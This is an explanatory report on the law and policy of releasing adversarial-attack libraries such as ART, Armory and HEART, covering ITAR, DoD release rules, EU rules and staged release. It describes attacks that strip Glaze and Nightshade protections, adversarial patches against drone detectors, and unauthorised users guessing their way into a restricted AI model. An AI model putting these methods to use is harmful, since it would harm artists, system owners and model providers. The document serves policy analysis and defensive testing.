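Some entries on the list cover software only if it is "specially designed". According to CustomsMobile's text, this includes software for use in or with a defence article, with some exceptions. The two that matter most for attack libraries exempt software that its developers wrote for general purposes, with no particular product in mind, and software that they knew would serve both military and civilian products. The developers have to prove this with documents from the time of development, such as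 design notes, marketing plans or contracts. A team building a tool for hospitals and the DoD should therefore record both uses at the start.

Category XI(b) of the U.S. Munitions List might cover a detector for reconnaissance images. It covers certain electronic intelligence systems and software. KPMG's *U.S. State Department extends temporary modification of USML Category XI(b)* (2026) quotes the entry as including those that "analyze and produce information from" the electromagnetic spectrum, which includes light. The entry also covers items specially designed to counteract such intelligence work, which could include a patch. This wording is temporary, but in August 2026 the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026) extended it to August 2028.

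A contractor fails this check if it writes an attack against the targeting camera of one fighter aircraft, with no civilian use in mind, and emails it to a partner abroad. In doubtful cases, a developer can ask the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction determination, a ruling on which regulations apply. Under BIS's rules, exporters can't rely on a BIS classification instead to show that an item falls under the EAR.

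### What "public domain" requires

Information in the public domain is outside ITAR (eCFR), but the term is narrower than "published" in the EAR. ITAR's list of ways to make information public includes bookshops, public libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States, but doesn't mention websites. Public release in any other form also counts, but only after the responsible government department has approved it. A developer who posts controlled technical data without approval therefore can't count on the exclusion.

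ITAR's fundamental-research exclusion is also narrower, because it covers only research at accredited universities and colleges in the United States. On a project like GARD, it could cover a university's work but not the work of IBM or Two Six Technologies. It also doesn't apply if the government pays for the research and imposes specific controls on who may see the results.

### Help for foreign armed forces

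ITAR also covers "defence services", which the eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service* defines to include helping foreigners to develop, test, repair or use defence articles, as well as training foreign forces. Defence articles include foreign-made equipment of the kinds on the US list, so helping another country to test its own armed drone can count as a defence service.

Making the code public doesn't remove the restriction on defence services. Americans need the State Department's approval to provide them even if the services involve no technical data, according to the current rule on Lexaris, a site that tracks legislation. The 2012 text of *ITAR Part 124* already required approval for services that rely entirely on public information.

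An American ART maintainer who fixes a general bug that a foreign officer reported is probably not providing a defence service, because the fix concerns the library and not a weapon. Spending a week helping that officer's air force run ART against its drone's target detector probably would be a defence service, and a maintainer who did this without approval would fail the check even if all the code were public.

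### Code that the DoD has paid for

A standard clause in DoD contracts bars contractors from releasing unclassified information about their work without the contracting officer's written approval. It makes exceptions for information already public and for work that the officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research. Before approving a release, the DoD can send the material for prepublication review, in which officials check for classified or sensitive content. If the approval comes from the department responsible for the technology, the released material can also fall outside ITAR controls.

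DoD offices mark technical material with a distribution statement, a letter that determines who may have it.

| Statement | Who may have the material |
|---|---|
| A | Anyone |
| B | US government agencies |
| C | US government agencies and their contractors |
| D | The DoD and its US contractors |
| E | The DoD only |
| F | Only those whom the responsible DoD office approves |

Developers can release code as open source only under Distribution Statement A. Code that meets the criteria for Statements B through F is "controlled technical information". A contractor would fail this check by posting a module marked Statement D, even if the rest of the project was public.

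In a January 2022 memo, *Software Development and Open Source Software*, the DoD's chief information officer set out the department's open-source policy and described two concerns (Sherman, 2022). Enemies could slip malicious code into public software that DoD systems use, and the DoD could give away key innovations by sharing its own code carelessly. To address the first, Sherman required open-source software to undergo the same supply-chain checks and security tests as any other product. He also told managers to put key innovations in separate modules, so that the rest of a system could use and share open code.

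The modules to protect are those that contain "critical technology", meaning technology that is new or more advanced in an area of significant military use, or that relates to a specific military weakness of a possible enemy. Sherman warned managers not to protect whole programs when only some components were novel. He made release the default for code outside national security systems, such as those for intelligence and weapons. The exceptions were critical technology, code that the government had no right to release, and code that another law restricted.

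Separate modules suit a library like ART because its attacks already work through a common wrapper. The DoD can keep a wrapper for a secret model private without changing the public attack. But the separation doesn't work if the public part reveals secret details, for example through a test file that contains the sensor's resolution and colour response.

Sherman also advised against creating DoD-only versions of public projects, because the DoD would have to maintain them alone. He wanted improvements to go back to the original project. Once an improvement is lawfully public there, it is outside the EAR, so contributing it back is often the simplest option legally as well as the easiest to maintain.

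### What changed in September 2026

The Department of War (the DoD's newer name) issued DoD Instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on 8 September 2026. The instruction doesn't cancel or mention Sherman's memo, so officials apparently have to apply both.

| | 2022 memo | 2026 instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Code to hold back | Critical technology and anything under Statements B to F | Code with a military or space application |
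| Who may share that code | Partners who sign a non-disclosure agreement, if anyone | Teams across the DoD |
| Other code | Public by default outside national security systems | Open development, with public release encouraged |
| Licences | Apache, BSD, MIT, GPL and LGPL | Permissive, widely recognised licences |

The change in what to withhold matters most for attack libraries. Under the memo, managers could usually release routine military code because it wasn't an advance. The instruction makes even routine code controlled technical information as soon as it is written, if it has a military application.

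The scope of the restriction is unclear because the wording varies. One paragraph restricts code with a "military or space application", while the next calls for open development of code without a "specific" one. ART has many military applications but was not written for any specific one, so it would be releasable if the restriction covers only specific applications, but its release would be doubtful if the restriction covers any military application. The narrower reading seems more likely, since the instruction encourages public release and almost any useful software has some military application. The programme manager or authorising official makes the decision, so two offices could treat similar modules differently.

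The instruction does not apply to code funded by research and prototype budgets until it moves into acquisition or operational use. A new research programme like GARD would therefore be exempt at first. If the CDAO later adopted the results for routine testing, the instruction could apply to the DoD's version.

The change in licences would not affect ART, whose MIT licence satisfies both documents. The GPL may no longer qualify, because anyone who distributes a modified version of GPL-licensed software must make its source code available on the same terms.

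Before any release, DoD teams must also remove personal and other sensitive data from the code, documentation, issue discussions and commit history. A team fails this requirement if it deletes a sensor's specifications from the current version but leaves them in an earlier public one.

### The European rules

The EU's dual-use regulation (2021/821) treats public code much as the EAR do. Its control list doesn't apply to software that is available without restrictions on further dissemination, and a copyright licence doesn't count as a restriction. This exemption also covers public encryption software, without the American condition about non-standard cryptography.

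Private code needs its own assessment in Europe too, even if it isn't on the list. A national authority can require a licence for unlisted items that may be for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, and an exporter who knows of such a use has to report it. Military end use includes using test equipment to develop weapons. A Dutch company would break the reporting rule if it knowingly sent a private version of ART to an embargoed country's missile maker without telling the authorities.

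The regulation also controls technical assistance with listed dual-use items, but it exempts the sharing of public information. This exemption makes it more lenient than ITAR's rule on defence services, although the comparison is limited because EU member states control military goods and related services under their own laws.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products on the EU market, not exports. It defines an "open-source software steward" as an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. The Linux Foundation would probably be ART's steward. A steward must have a documented policy for secure development and handling vulnerabilities, and must cooperate with the authorities. Depending on its role, it may also have to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. These duties are lighter than a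 manufacturer's, and stewards don't face fines under the Act.

Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027. From that later date, a foundation would fail the check if it hosted a commercially used library without a security policy. The relevant vulnerabilities are flaws in the library itself, such as a bug that lets an attacker take over the tester's computer with a malicious model file. A customer's image classifier that fails under PGD is not a vulnerability in ART.

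The Act exempts products made or modified exclusively for defence. A version adapted only for armed forces could therefore be exempt while the open-source library has to comply, the reverse of the position under export law.

### Three files put through the checks

Suppose an American contractor wants to add three files from a DoD project to ART. The table covers the case where the sensor is a defence article.

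| Check | Published attack | Wrapper for a military data format | Patch tuned to a fielded sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAR | Passes once public | Passes once public, if ITAR doesn't apply | ITAR takes precedence |
| ITAR | Passes | Depends on the format | Probably fails |
| DoD release | Should pass | Needs a decision by the manager | Fails |
| EU export rules | Passes once public | Depends on the format | Probably needs a national arms licence |

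The published attack is a new implementation of PGD. It works on any image classifier, and the contractor's design notes mention hospitals as well as the DoD. That makes it general-purpose software under ITAR, and the EAR stops applying to it once it is in the public repository. The contractor still needs the DoD's approval, but a manager would have little reason to refuse, because only the code is new and it contains nothing about a military system.

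The wrapper turns military image files into arrays that ART can use, and whether ITAR allows its release depends largely on the file format. NITF, a military imagery format, has a public specification, and free mapping software can already read it. ITAR should allow the release of a wrapper for NITF if the contractor's records show that it was meant for civilian users too. It would probably not allow the release of a wrapper for a private format that only one missile's camera uses, because that wrapper is software for use with a defence article and would reveal how the missile stores its data.

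The DoD's two policies may lead to different decisions even for NITF. Reading a file is hardly critical technology, so the 2022 memo favours release. Under the 2026 instruction, a cautious manager could decide that a reader for military imagery has a military application and keep it inside the DoD. The contractor can reduce this difficulty by putting a general image reader into ART and keeping the details of the military format in a small private module.

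The patch is much harder to clear. If the sensor belongs to the United States, the patch reveals how to defeat it, and officials may have to classify the file. If the sensor belongs to a possible enemy, the patch relates to a specific military weakness of that enemy, and the DoD's definition of critical technology includes such information. Posting the file without government approval would not put it in ITAR's public domain, and the DoD would be unlikely to approve. The contractor could still publish the general code that optimised the patch if it removed the sensor's data and the settings that depend on them.

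The outcome could be different if a university without DoD funding made a similar patch for a commercial drone that an army had bought in a shop. The drone might not be on the Munitions List, in which case the researchers could publish the patch without a licence. The patch might help a militia as much as the contractor's, but under export law the researchers would decide whether to release it.

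## Choosing what to release and who may have it

When the law leaves the choice to the developers, they can decide separately who gets each part of a library. For example, they can publish the attack code, keep the test data to themselves and send a finished adversarial patch only to the owner of the system it defeats.

### Six forms of release

The table runs from the most open form to the most closed.

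| Form | What it protects | What it costs defenders | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything public | Nothing by secrecy, though outsiders can find and report faults | Nothing | Attackers get any sensitive part at once, and nobody can recall it |
| Public code; private data, models and test results | Facts about the system under test | Outsiders can't reproduce the results | The public part reveals a secret, or an attacker builds a good substitute for the model |
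| Delayed release | Owners who can repair their systems in time | Other testers have to wait | Owners don't use the time, or somebody else publishes first |
| Access for vetted users | The tool, from people who can't pass the checks | Paperwork, waiting and mistaken rejections | An approved user shares the tool or the account |
| Finished program without source code | The details of how it works | They can't inspect, adapt or repair it | Attackers study its output or take it apart |
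| No release | A method that nobody else has found | Other owners can't run the test | Somebody leaks or reinvents the method |

Vetted access is harder to enforce for a download than for an online service. In February 2023 Meta began giving the first version of its language model Llama to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted a copy publicly. A company that runs a tool on its own servers can monitor its use and close accounts. But a hosted attack tool needs a copy of the model under test, or at least a connection to it, and few armed forces would give an outside company access to a targeting model.

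The closed forms also have a cost for the developers themselves, because fewer outsiders can tell them that something doesn't work.

### How Armory became public

Two Six Technologies had developed Armory, GARD's testbed, in public since 2019. In 2023 the company began a new version for the CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which supplies tools for testing military AI models. The new version started as a copy of the old one but soon became very different, and Two Six kept it on a closed server. The company cited no particular danger in the code. According to Two Six Labs' *Armory open-source strategy*, written for JATIC's leaders, the CDAO had not fully decided how JATIC should handle open source.

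Besides keeping the new version on the closed server, Two Six had put it on the Python Package Index, the public site from which most Python users install software, as a convenience to other JATIC contractors. It was listed under the working name "charmory". A package written purely in Python normally contains readable source code, so anyone who came across the name could probably have read the code. The closed server therefore mainly kept the developers' plans and discussions private.

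Two Six proposed to make the new version the next public release of Armory by the end of 2023, under the same MIT licence. The public GitHub repository would be the master copy, and JATIC's internal server would copy changes from it about once a minute. Two Six advised against copying in both directions because changes to the two copies could conflict.

Copying in one direction also meant that bug reports from the public would reach the internal server, but notes that JATIC staff wrote there would not reach GitHub. A military tester could therefore record that an attack had worked on a particular model without making that public, while everyone still used the same code.

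Anyone could propose a change to the public version, but only Two Six's staff could merge it. Even the staff could not write directly to the main branches, so no careless or malicious employee could alter them alone. An engineer who approved an outsider's change was as responsible for it as if they had written it. These rules also address Sherman's worry about malicious code in public software.

The move happened slightly ahead of schedule. Two Six Labs archived *jatic-armory*, a backup of the work from JATIC's server, on 19 October 2023. By then, the backup was already directing users to the new public repository. The public library, armory-library, credits a DARPA contract and an Army contract for JATIC. Two Six Labs also provides a free notebook that runs in a web browser and uses PGD to attack a classifier of food photographs.

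Publication didn't bring many users by itself. In the summer of 2025, Ecosyste.ms recorded 18 "stars", or bookmarks by GitHub users, for the new library. It listed 183 for the old version, which had been available for longer, and the new name meant starting again from zero. Still, a public library does little for defenders who don't know that it exists, and renaming it can lose people who knew it by the old name.

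The rest of JATIC's server stayed closed to the public. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a presentation about the programme, invites people to join with an email address from the military, the government or a government-affiliated research centre. This check is easy to run, but it shows only where people work, so it admits an official with no need for the tools and excludes a small drone maker that has never tested its detector.

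The CDAO's presentation lists eleven tools and marks five as already open source. The five include the tools most useful to an attacker, ART and Armory, which are the only two the presentation describes as tools for adversarial attacks. The unmarked tools include one that splits a dataset into training and test sets and one that writes test reports in PowerPoint. Whether a tool was released evidently depended more on its history than on its danger, which can easily happen when an office decides project by project.

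### Glaze and Nightshade

The best-documented case of withholding source code is Glaze (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), a program that makes barely visible changes to a picture before an artist posts it online. An image generator trained on the altered pictures should imitate the wrong style. The artist is using an adversarial attack defensively, against the forger's model.

The same group at the University of Chicago also made Nightshade, which poisons the training of image generators. *Nightshade* (2023) presents it as a way to discourage companies from collecting pictures whose owners have opted out. A small number of altered pictures can damage what a model learns about a subject, so companies that ignore the owners' wishes risk damaging their models. The group released Nightshade as a program for Windows and Mac.

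The developers say on the Glaze website that they made Glaze free but not open source "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks". This is a modest claim, and they also warn there that a future algorithm could overcome the protection. They have no commercial reason for secrecy, since research grants pay for the work and they charge nothing.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They had the code for the other two, but the Glaze team was unable to share its own, so the researchers ran the Windows program and studied only its output. Their most successful attack, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to a protected picture and then enlarges it with an ordinary upscaling model, which removes the noise and much of the protection.

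For each of ten artists, researchers trained one image generator on 18 protected pictures and another on unprotected work. Five people then compared each image from the first generator with one from the second. They would prefer the first generator's image about 50 per cent of the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly. With noisy upscaling, the median rate was above 40 per cent for all three protection tools.

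Glaze's secret code therefore gave it no obvious advantage over two tools with public code. Ten artists are a small sample and the tools differ in other ways, so the experiment can't show exactly how much secrecy helped. But the attack used nothing specific to Glaze, so it would have worked the same way with or without Glaze's source code.

Glaze often failed even when nobody tried to remove it. With a standard training script, people preferred the forgery in 30 per cent of comparisons, although the original evaluation implied at most 10 per cent. The Glaze team shared its own script with Hönig and colleagues, who traced the difference to small variations between the two scripts. Outsiders could have found this weakness sooner, and without the developers' help, if the evaluation code had been public.

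*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later attack that used the tools' output. The researchers trained a model on publicly available protected pictures to recognise the changes such tools make and remove them. Anyone with the free program can make more protected pictures from pictures of their own. The University of Cambridge reported that LightShed detected pictures protected by Nightshade with 99.98 per cent accuracy, but this figure does not measure how good the pictures look after LightShed has removed the protection.

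LightShed's developers chose vetted access, offering the code on the LightShed website by email request and for research only. This probably delayed misuse by months at most, because forgers could use ordinary image models instead. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to general image models with instructions such as "Denoise this image". They removed six kinds of protection without assuming any knowledge of how the protections worked, and in a user study on Mist their results were significantly better than LightShed's.

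The Glaze team replied to Hönig and colleagues by releasing version 2.1. The team said that noisy upscaling often damages faces and detailed textures, and that imperfect protection is still useful, as it is with antivirus software. The comparison holds for artists' future work, because even weak protection makes forgers do more work, but not for pictures already online. An antivirus update protects the computer that installs it, whereas a new version of Glaze can't change the copies that a forger has already downloaded.

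Withholding the source and publishing only a finished program makes even less sense for an attack tool than for a protective one, because it hinders honest testers more than beginners who want to cause damage. A tester usually needs the source to connect the attack to an unusual model or to find out why it failed. A beginner can use a working program without understanding it, and a finished program with buttons is easier to use than a library.

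### When a delay helps

Nicholas Carlini, who took part in the attack on Glaze, recommends in *Why I attack* (2024) waiting to disclose a weakness if the system's owners can fix it and publishing quickly if they can't. When he and his colleagues found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, they gave OpenAI 90 days to fix it. They sent the Glaze team a draft to check for errors, but saw no point in waiting for a fix, because every day of delay would lead more artists to post pictures with a protection that didn't work.

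The rule depends on people being able to stop using the faulty product. As a student, Carlini found a flaw in an old computer system at his university that let him alter other students' enrolment. Nobody who had built the system was still there, and the students had no alternative, so he kept quiet for four years. An air force whose detector is vulnerable to a new adversarial patch is in much the same position. It can't ground its drones for a year while engineers retrain the model, and publishing the attack would only show the enemy how to fool the detector.

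A hospital about to buy a detector would benefit from an early warning about a weakness found in a similar one. To give that warning without helping attackers, developers can describe the weakness straight away but withhold the code that exploits it. This doesn't work if the description is enough to rebuild the attack, which becomes more likely as AI agents get better at writing code.

Nobody can count on a long delay, either. Carlini and his colleagues found another weakness, which let them steal part of a language model, and they waited for OpenAI to fix it before publishing. A week after they published, somebody else who had found the same attack independently published it too.

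### Published advice and vetted access in 2026

Researchers proposed graded release well before companies adopted it. Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone's *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (2019), a paper on fake video and audio, treats what to release, when to release it and whom to give it to as separate choices. One of its suggestions is to approve people for a "safety level" and then give them all the material at that level. Ovadya and Whittlestone expected such arrangements to be burdensome for a single laboratory and wanted shared institutions to support them.

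The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups, concentrated on process. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) asks researchers to write about possible harms in their papers, research leaders to consider those harms early in a project, and conferences to review risky papers separately. This advice helps most before the code exists. For example, DARPA ruled out new attacks in its call for GARD, a decision that would have been harder after a team had spent two years developing one. The advice offers little help to a maintainer who has a finished module and must choose between a public repository and a restricted one.

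AI companies now run something close to Ovadya and Whittlestone's safety levels for models that find flaws in software. Such models serve both attack and defence. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access for security professionals, while the company's generally available models block most security work. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company would extend its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and that customers in the highest tiers would get a version of its model with fewer restrictions.

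OpenAI wants to automate checks based on objective criteria, such as proof of identity, so that its staff don't decide case by case who deserves to defend themselves. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from limiting what the models can do to verifying who uses them. However, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported in November that the company started with a small number of approved customers for its newest security model.

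The first prominent failure of restricted access came on the day in April when Anthropic announced that it would give its Mythos model to a limited number of companies. A handful of people in a private online forum also got in that day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, Fortune (2026) reported, and the group guessed where the model was from leaked information about the company's habits. They apparently didn't use it for attacks. Vetting customers, however carefully, doesn't cover other people who have a way in.

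The maintainers of a library like ART would find these schemes hard to copy. The companies have paying customers and staff to vet them, and they keep the model on their own servers, where they can see what people do with it. OpenAI warns that customers who want it to keep no records of their requests may face limits, because it then can't see how they use the model. An armed force testing a secret system would want that arrangement. The maintainers would also lose control of the code as soon as the first approved user downloaded it.

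Vetting may still be worthwhile for a short period. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called the present a "defender's window", meaning a limited time in which defenders can use advanced AI before strong offensive tools become widely available. On that view, restricted access only has to last long enough for defenders to make repairs. The same reasoning applies to a new attack on image detectors, if the approved users can repair the weaknesses they find. That reasoning can't justify restricting PGD, which attackers have had for years.

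### Licences that forbid military or harmful use

Some developers publish their code but forbid certain uses in the licence. The programmer Douglas Crockford added a line to one of his licences requiring people to use the software "for Good, not Evil". He later said that IBM's lawyers had asked for an exemption, and that he had given the company permission to use the software for evil. The clause worried a company that intended no harm, though a criminal would have ignored it.

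A licence like this is not open source as most developers use the term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, doesn't allow a licence to discriminate against any group of people or any field of work, and a ban on military use discriminates against a field of work. The ban would also rule out the DoD's own work on ART and conflict with the DoD's 2026 instruction, which calls for permissive, widely recognised licences.

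Courts can enforce the conditions of a public licence, at least against a company within their reach. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that someone who breaks the conditions of an open-source licence may be infringing copyright. Licences are harder to enforce against armed forces. If the US government infringes a copyright, federal law lets the owner sue for money but not for a court order to stop, and the same applies to contractors acting with the government's authorisation. Suing a foreign army would be harder still.

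The owner also has to find out about the use. Attack libraries leave so few traces that a maintainer would rarely have evidence to take to court.

Meta's experience with Llama shows that a ban on military use can do little once people have a copy. Llama's terms included such a ban, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early version for military purposes. Meta called this unauthorised but could not take the model back, so the ban mainly restrained armed forces that chose to obey it. Days after the report, Meta allowed US defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

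If ART's maintainers added such a clause now, it would cover only future versions. Anyone could keep using the last MIT-licensed version, or develop it further under a new name.

Use restrictions work better as the terms of an account. OpenAI forbids even its approved security users to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission. It knows who these users are and runs the model itself, so it has a chance of noticing a breach and can cut off the person responsible. Developers have little power to enforce a ban on harmful use of code that anyone can download, and the ban may put off honest users whose lawyers can't tell what it forbids.

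### A procedure for sorting a library

Once the code has passed the legal checks, maintainers can decide on each module separately. They can use the procedure below to estimate marginal risk without inventing numbers for it. It begins with specificity because a mistake there does the most harm.

1. Does the part contain or reveal facts about a system in service? If so, give it only to the system's owner and the testers whom the owner approves. Move any general code into a separate part and put that through the procedure on its own.
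2. Can people already get an equivalent? If so, publish.
3. If the part is new, does it take an expert to use it? If so, publish the code but no ready-made results, such as patches that are ready to print.
4. If a beginner can use it, can owners install a defence that works? If so, tell them about the attack, set a date that gives them time, and publish on that date. If not, publish a description of the weakness that doesn't give away the method, restrict the code to vetted testers and review the decision every six months.

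In the second step, an "equivalent" means code that runs, so a paper with equations is not enough. For the third step, the maintainer could give the module and a current AI agent to a programmer who has never worked on machine learning, and see whether the programmer can fool an unfamiliar model within a day. Without the agent, the test would overestimate how much skill an attacker needs.

The table applies the procedure to ART. The first three parts exist, and the rest are imaginary additions.

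| Part | In-service system? | New? | Easy to use? | Working defence? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | No | No | – | – | Publish |
| General code for making patches | No | No | – | – | Publish |
| Defence that compresses images | No | No | – | – | Publish |
| Attack that an expert must tune for each detector | No | Yes | No | – | Publish without finished patches |
| Attack that works on many detectors unchanged, but not after retraining | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Publish after owners have had time to retrain |
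| The same attack, if retraining doesn't help | No | Yes | Yes | No | Describe the weakness; vetted testers get the code |
| Patch made for the detector on an army's drone | Yes | – | – | – | Owner and approved testers only |
| Results of testing that drone | Yes | – | – | – | Owner and approved testers only |

Most of ART would pass at the second step, because its attacks come from published research and other libraries contain many of them. Only a few additions require difficult decisions, so a maintainer doesn't need a committee to examine every change. A contributor could answer the four questions when proposing a new module, and a second person could check the answers.

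A new defence should normally be public, even though attackers can then practise against it. Glaze's developers kept their code secret, but outsiders still broke the protection, and the secrecy made its faults harder to find. But the exact settings of a defence on a particular drone should stay with the drone's owner under the first step, because they help an attacker much more than they help other defenders.

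An attack with no working defence is the hardest case. Some owners' systems will go untested because the owners fail the vetting or never hear of it, and one careless tester can leak the code to everybody. Reviewing the restriction every six months keeps it from outlasting its purpose. If working code for a similar attack has appeared elsewhere by then, the restriction hinders only the people who obey it, and the maintainer should publish.

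Decisions about the drone can also change once the army retires it. The patch then no longer concerns a system in service, unless another country still flies the same model or the replacement uses the same detector.

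## Adapting a public library for military testing

In March 2024, as GARD was winding down, DARPA's Matt Turek announced that the CDAO had received some of its tools. The transfer was already under way. Two Six Technologies had started a military version of Armory in 2023, and IBM's CDAO contract for HEART appears to date from the 2023 fiscal year, based on the contract number in HEART's documentation.

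According to DefenseScoop, Turek said at a think-tank event that DARPA works very early in the research pipeline and that the CDAO was a natural partner for the next stage. The CDAO was set up in 2022 to speed the adoption of AI. It could offer the same tools to every part of the DoD and customise them for military needs.

### The gaps JATIC was meant to fill

Military programmes were already testing their AI, but each tended to build its own tools. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, an account by one of the suppliers, describes the result as fragmented, with little assurance that one programme's software was mature or would work with another's. In its presentation on testing, the CDAO listed three problems:

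- DoD testers knew too little about AI.
- Tools were hard to scale across the department's many computer environments, platforms and missions.
- Few tools could reproduce realistic operating conditions.

The CDAO responded with JATIC, a collection of Python libraries for testing AI models. The office wanted testers without machine-learning expertise to reach an "80-90% solution" using its guides and tools. It also offered a ready-made platform called RAVEN to units without their own infrastructure.

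JATIC covers only the model, and began with image classification and object detection. The CDAO reasoned that a model test can serve many missions, whereas later stages of testing require knowledge of the particular mission. This scope suited ART, whose attacks were strongest on images, but it left the third problem largely unsolved because a program that alters image files can't reproduce battlefield conditions.

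| Supplier | What it brought to JATIC |
|---|---|
| IBM | ART, later adapted as HEART |
| Two Six Technologies | Armory |
| Kitware | A tool that shows which parts of an image influenced a model, and another that simulates sensor effects |
| MIT | Shared interfaces, and a tool for altering test data |
| MORSE Corp | Tools for dividing datasets, finding labelling errors and writing reports |
| ARiA | Measures of how datasets differ and change |
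| Quansight | A platform for data-science work |

ART was one of several research projects that the CDAO took over in this way. Kitware's tool for explaining models came out of another DARPA programme, and its sensor tool grew from work with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Kitware received $2.2 million for a one-year second phase, a rough guide to the cost of maintaining and extending two such tools.

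### What HEART changes

HEART is a thin layer on top of ART. The installable file for version 0.4.4 is only 33.3 kB, according to IBM's Python Package Index page, *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)*. HEART has modules for attacks, model wrappers and metrics, but a user who wants to run PGD still imports the publicly available attack from ART and puts a HEART wrapper around it.

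IBM selected a subset of ART's attacks for military testers. HEART's introduction sorts these attacks by whether an attacker could carry them out physically, how they alter the input, and whether they are white-box or black-box. The shorter list helps testers who are unfamiliar with most of ART's 74 attacks, but it also makes them more likely to overlook an attack that IBM left out. A model that passes every test in HEART has therefore been tested against fewer attacks than one that passes every test in ART.

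The wrappers connect ART to MAITE, the shared interfaces that let JATIC tools exchange models, data and metrics. MAITE began as "jatic-toolbox" and took its present name in December 2023, according to its changelog. It specifies what models, datasets, metrics and "augmentations" must look like to other software. Augmentations are anything that alters the images before the model receives them.

HEART represents attacks as augmentations. Kitware's sensor tool, NRTK, supplies its simulated effects in the same form, according to NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability*. A tester can therefore keep the detector, images and metric fixed while comparing a PGD attack with a simulated sensor fault. The comparison is useful because a detector that fails just as badly with a slightly blurred lens has a problem that can occur without an attack.

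MAITE's core depends on only two other packages. This helps on a closed military network, where staff may have to check every package before installing it. The developers hope that each compatible tool will attract more users, who will attract more tools, in what they call a "virtuous feedback cycle".

HEART also returns metadata with each attack so that someone else can check what the tester did. In the patch example below, the metadata contains the patch and a mask showing its shape and position. A useful record also needs the settings, the software versions and the exact model and images. The tutorial's datasets have the placeholder name "example", which a tester who copies the tutorial would have to replace for the record to show which data was used.

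The remaining additions are guides, worked examples and a front end that runs attacks with little or no programming. These address the CDAO's first problem. They also make the default settings more important, since a tester who can't read the code is unlikely to question the defaults.

### What "hardened" means

In HEART's full name, "hardened" seems to refer loosely to the software's smaller selection of methods and to JATIC's general aim of making research software more mature and usable. The word is easy to misread because, in computer security, hardening a system usually means removing what it doesn't need and configuring the rest to withstand attack.

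HEART's attacks aren't necessarily stronger than ART's, and passing a model through HEART doesn't necessarily make it robust. There is also no evidence that IBM protected HEART's own code better than ART's. The six benefits listed in HEART's introduction don't include an independent security audit. The introduction calls the library "operation-ready", which is the supplier's own description.

The version numbers are a reason for more caution, because programmers conventionally use numbers below 1.0 for software whose interfaces may still change. IBM's *heart-library* listing on the index Libraries.io gave 0.5.0 as the version to install in September 2025, and MAITE's *Explanation* pages showed that it had reached 0.8.2 by June 2026. A programme that adopts both should therefore record which versions it used.

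There is little public evidence that anyone has used HEART on a military system. The CDAO paid for it, and *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, a page accompanying a 2025 talk, lists drones and surveillance as intended uses. But neither that page nor HEART's documentation names a programme that has tested a model with it. Kitware wrote of JATIC's efforts to move tools into "more operational environments", which implies that adoption was still incomplete. A military office would have reason not to disclose weaknesses it had found in its drones, so HEART may have more users than the public record shows.

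### The drone-detection tutorial

HEART's *DoD Tutorial* shows how IBM expects a tester to work. It follows Amelia, a fictional test engineer on a DoD project that uses drones for surveillance and reconnaissance. The first part includes a warning that an almost invisible sticker could make a detector mistake a tank for a civilian car, but the exercise uses a public detector that has no label for tanks. Its five pictures come from VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs.

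Amelia measures the detector with mean average precision (mAP), which combines two kinds of error. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the reference box closely enough. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (area shared by the two boxes) / (total area covered by the two boxes)

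The tutorial requires an IoU of at least 0.5. Suppose some photographs contain four cars and the detector draws five boxes labelled "car". The table starts with the box that has the highest confidence score.

| Box | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | No | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | No | 0.60 | 0.75 |

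Average precision (AP) summarises the table in one number. With the tutorial's settings, the calculation uses eleven levels of recall:

AP = (1/11) · [ p(0) + p(0.1) + … + p(1) ]

Here p(r) is the best precision the detector reaches at a recall of r or higher. In the example, p(r) is 1 at the six recall levels up to 0.5, 0.75 at 0.6 and 0.7, and zero at the last three, because the detector never finds the fourth car, so AP is 7.5/11, or about 0.68. The mAP is the mean of the AP for each class. If the same detector had an AP of 0.20 for lorries, its mAP over the two classes would be 0.44.

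In Part 2 of HEART's *DoD Tutorial*, Amelia attacks the detector with PGD. The detector then reports a person where there is none, misses many vehicles and labels some signs and lorries as snowboards. In Part 3, she adds JPEG compression, one of ART's preprocessing defences, with the quality set to 25 out of 100. The false snowboard labels disappear, and the detector finds some of the vehicles it had missed.

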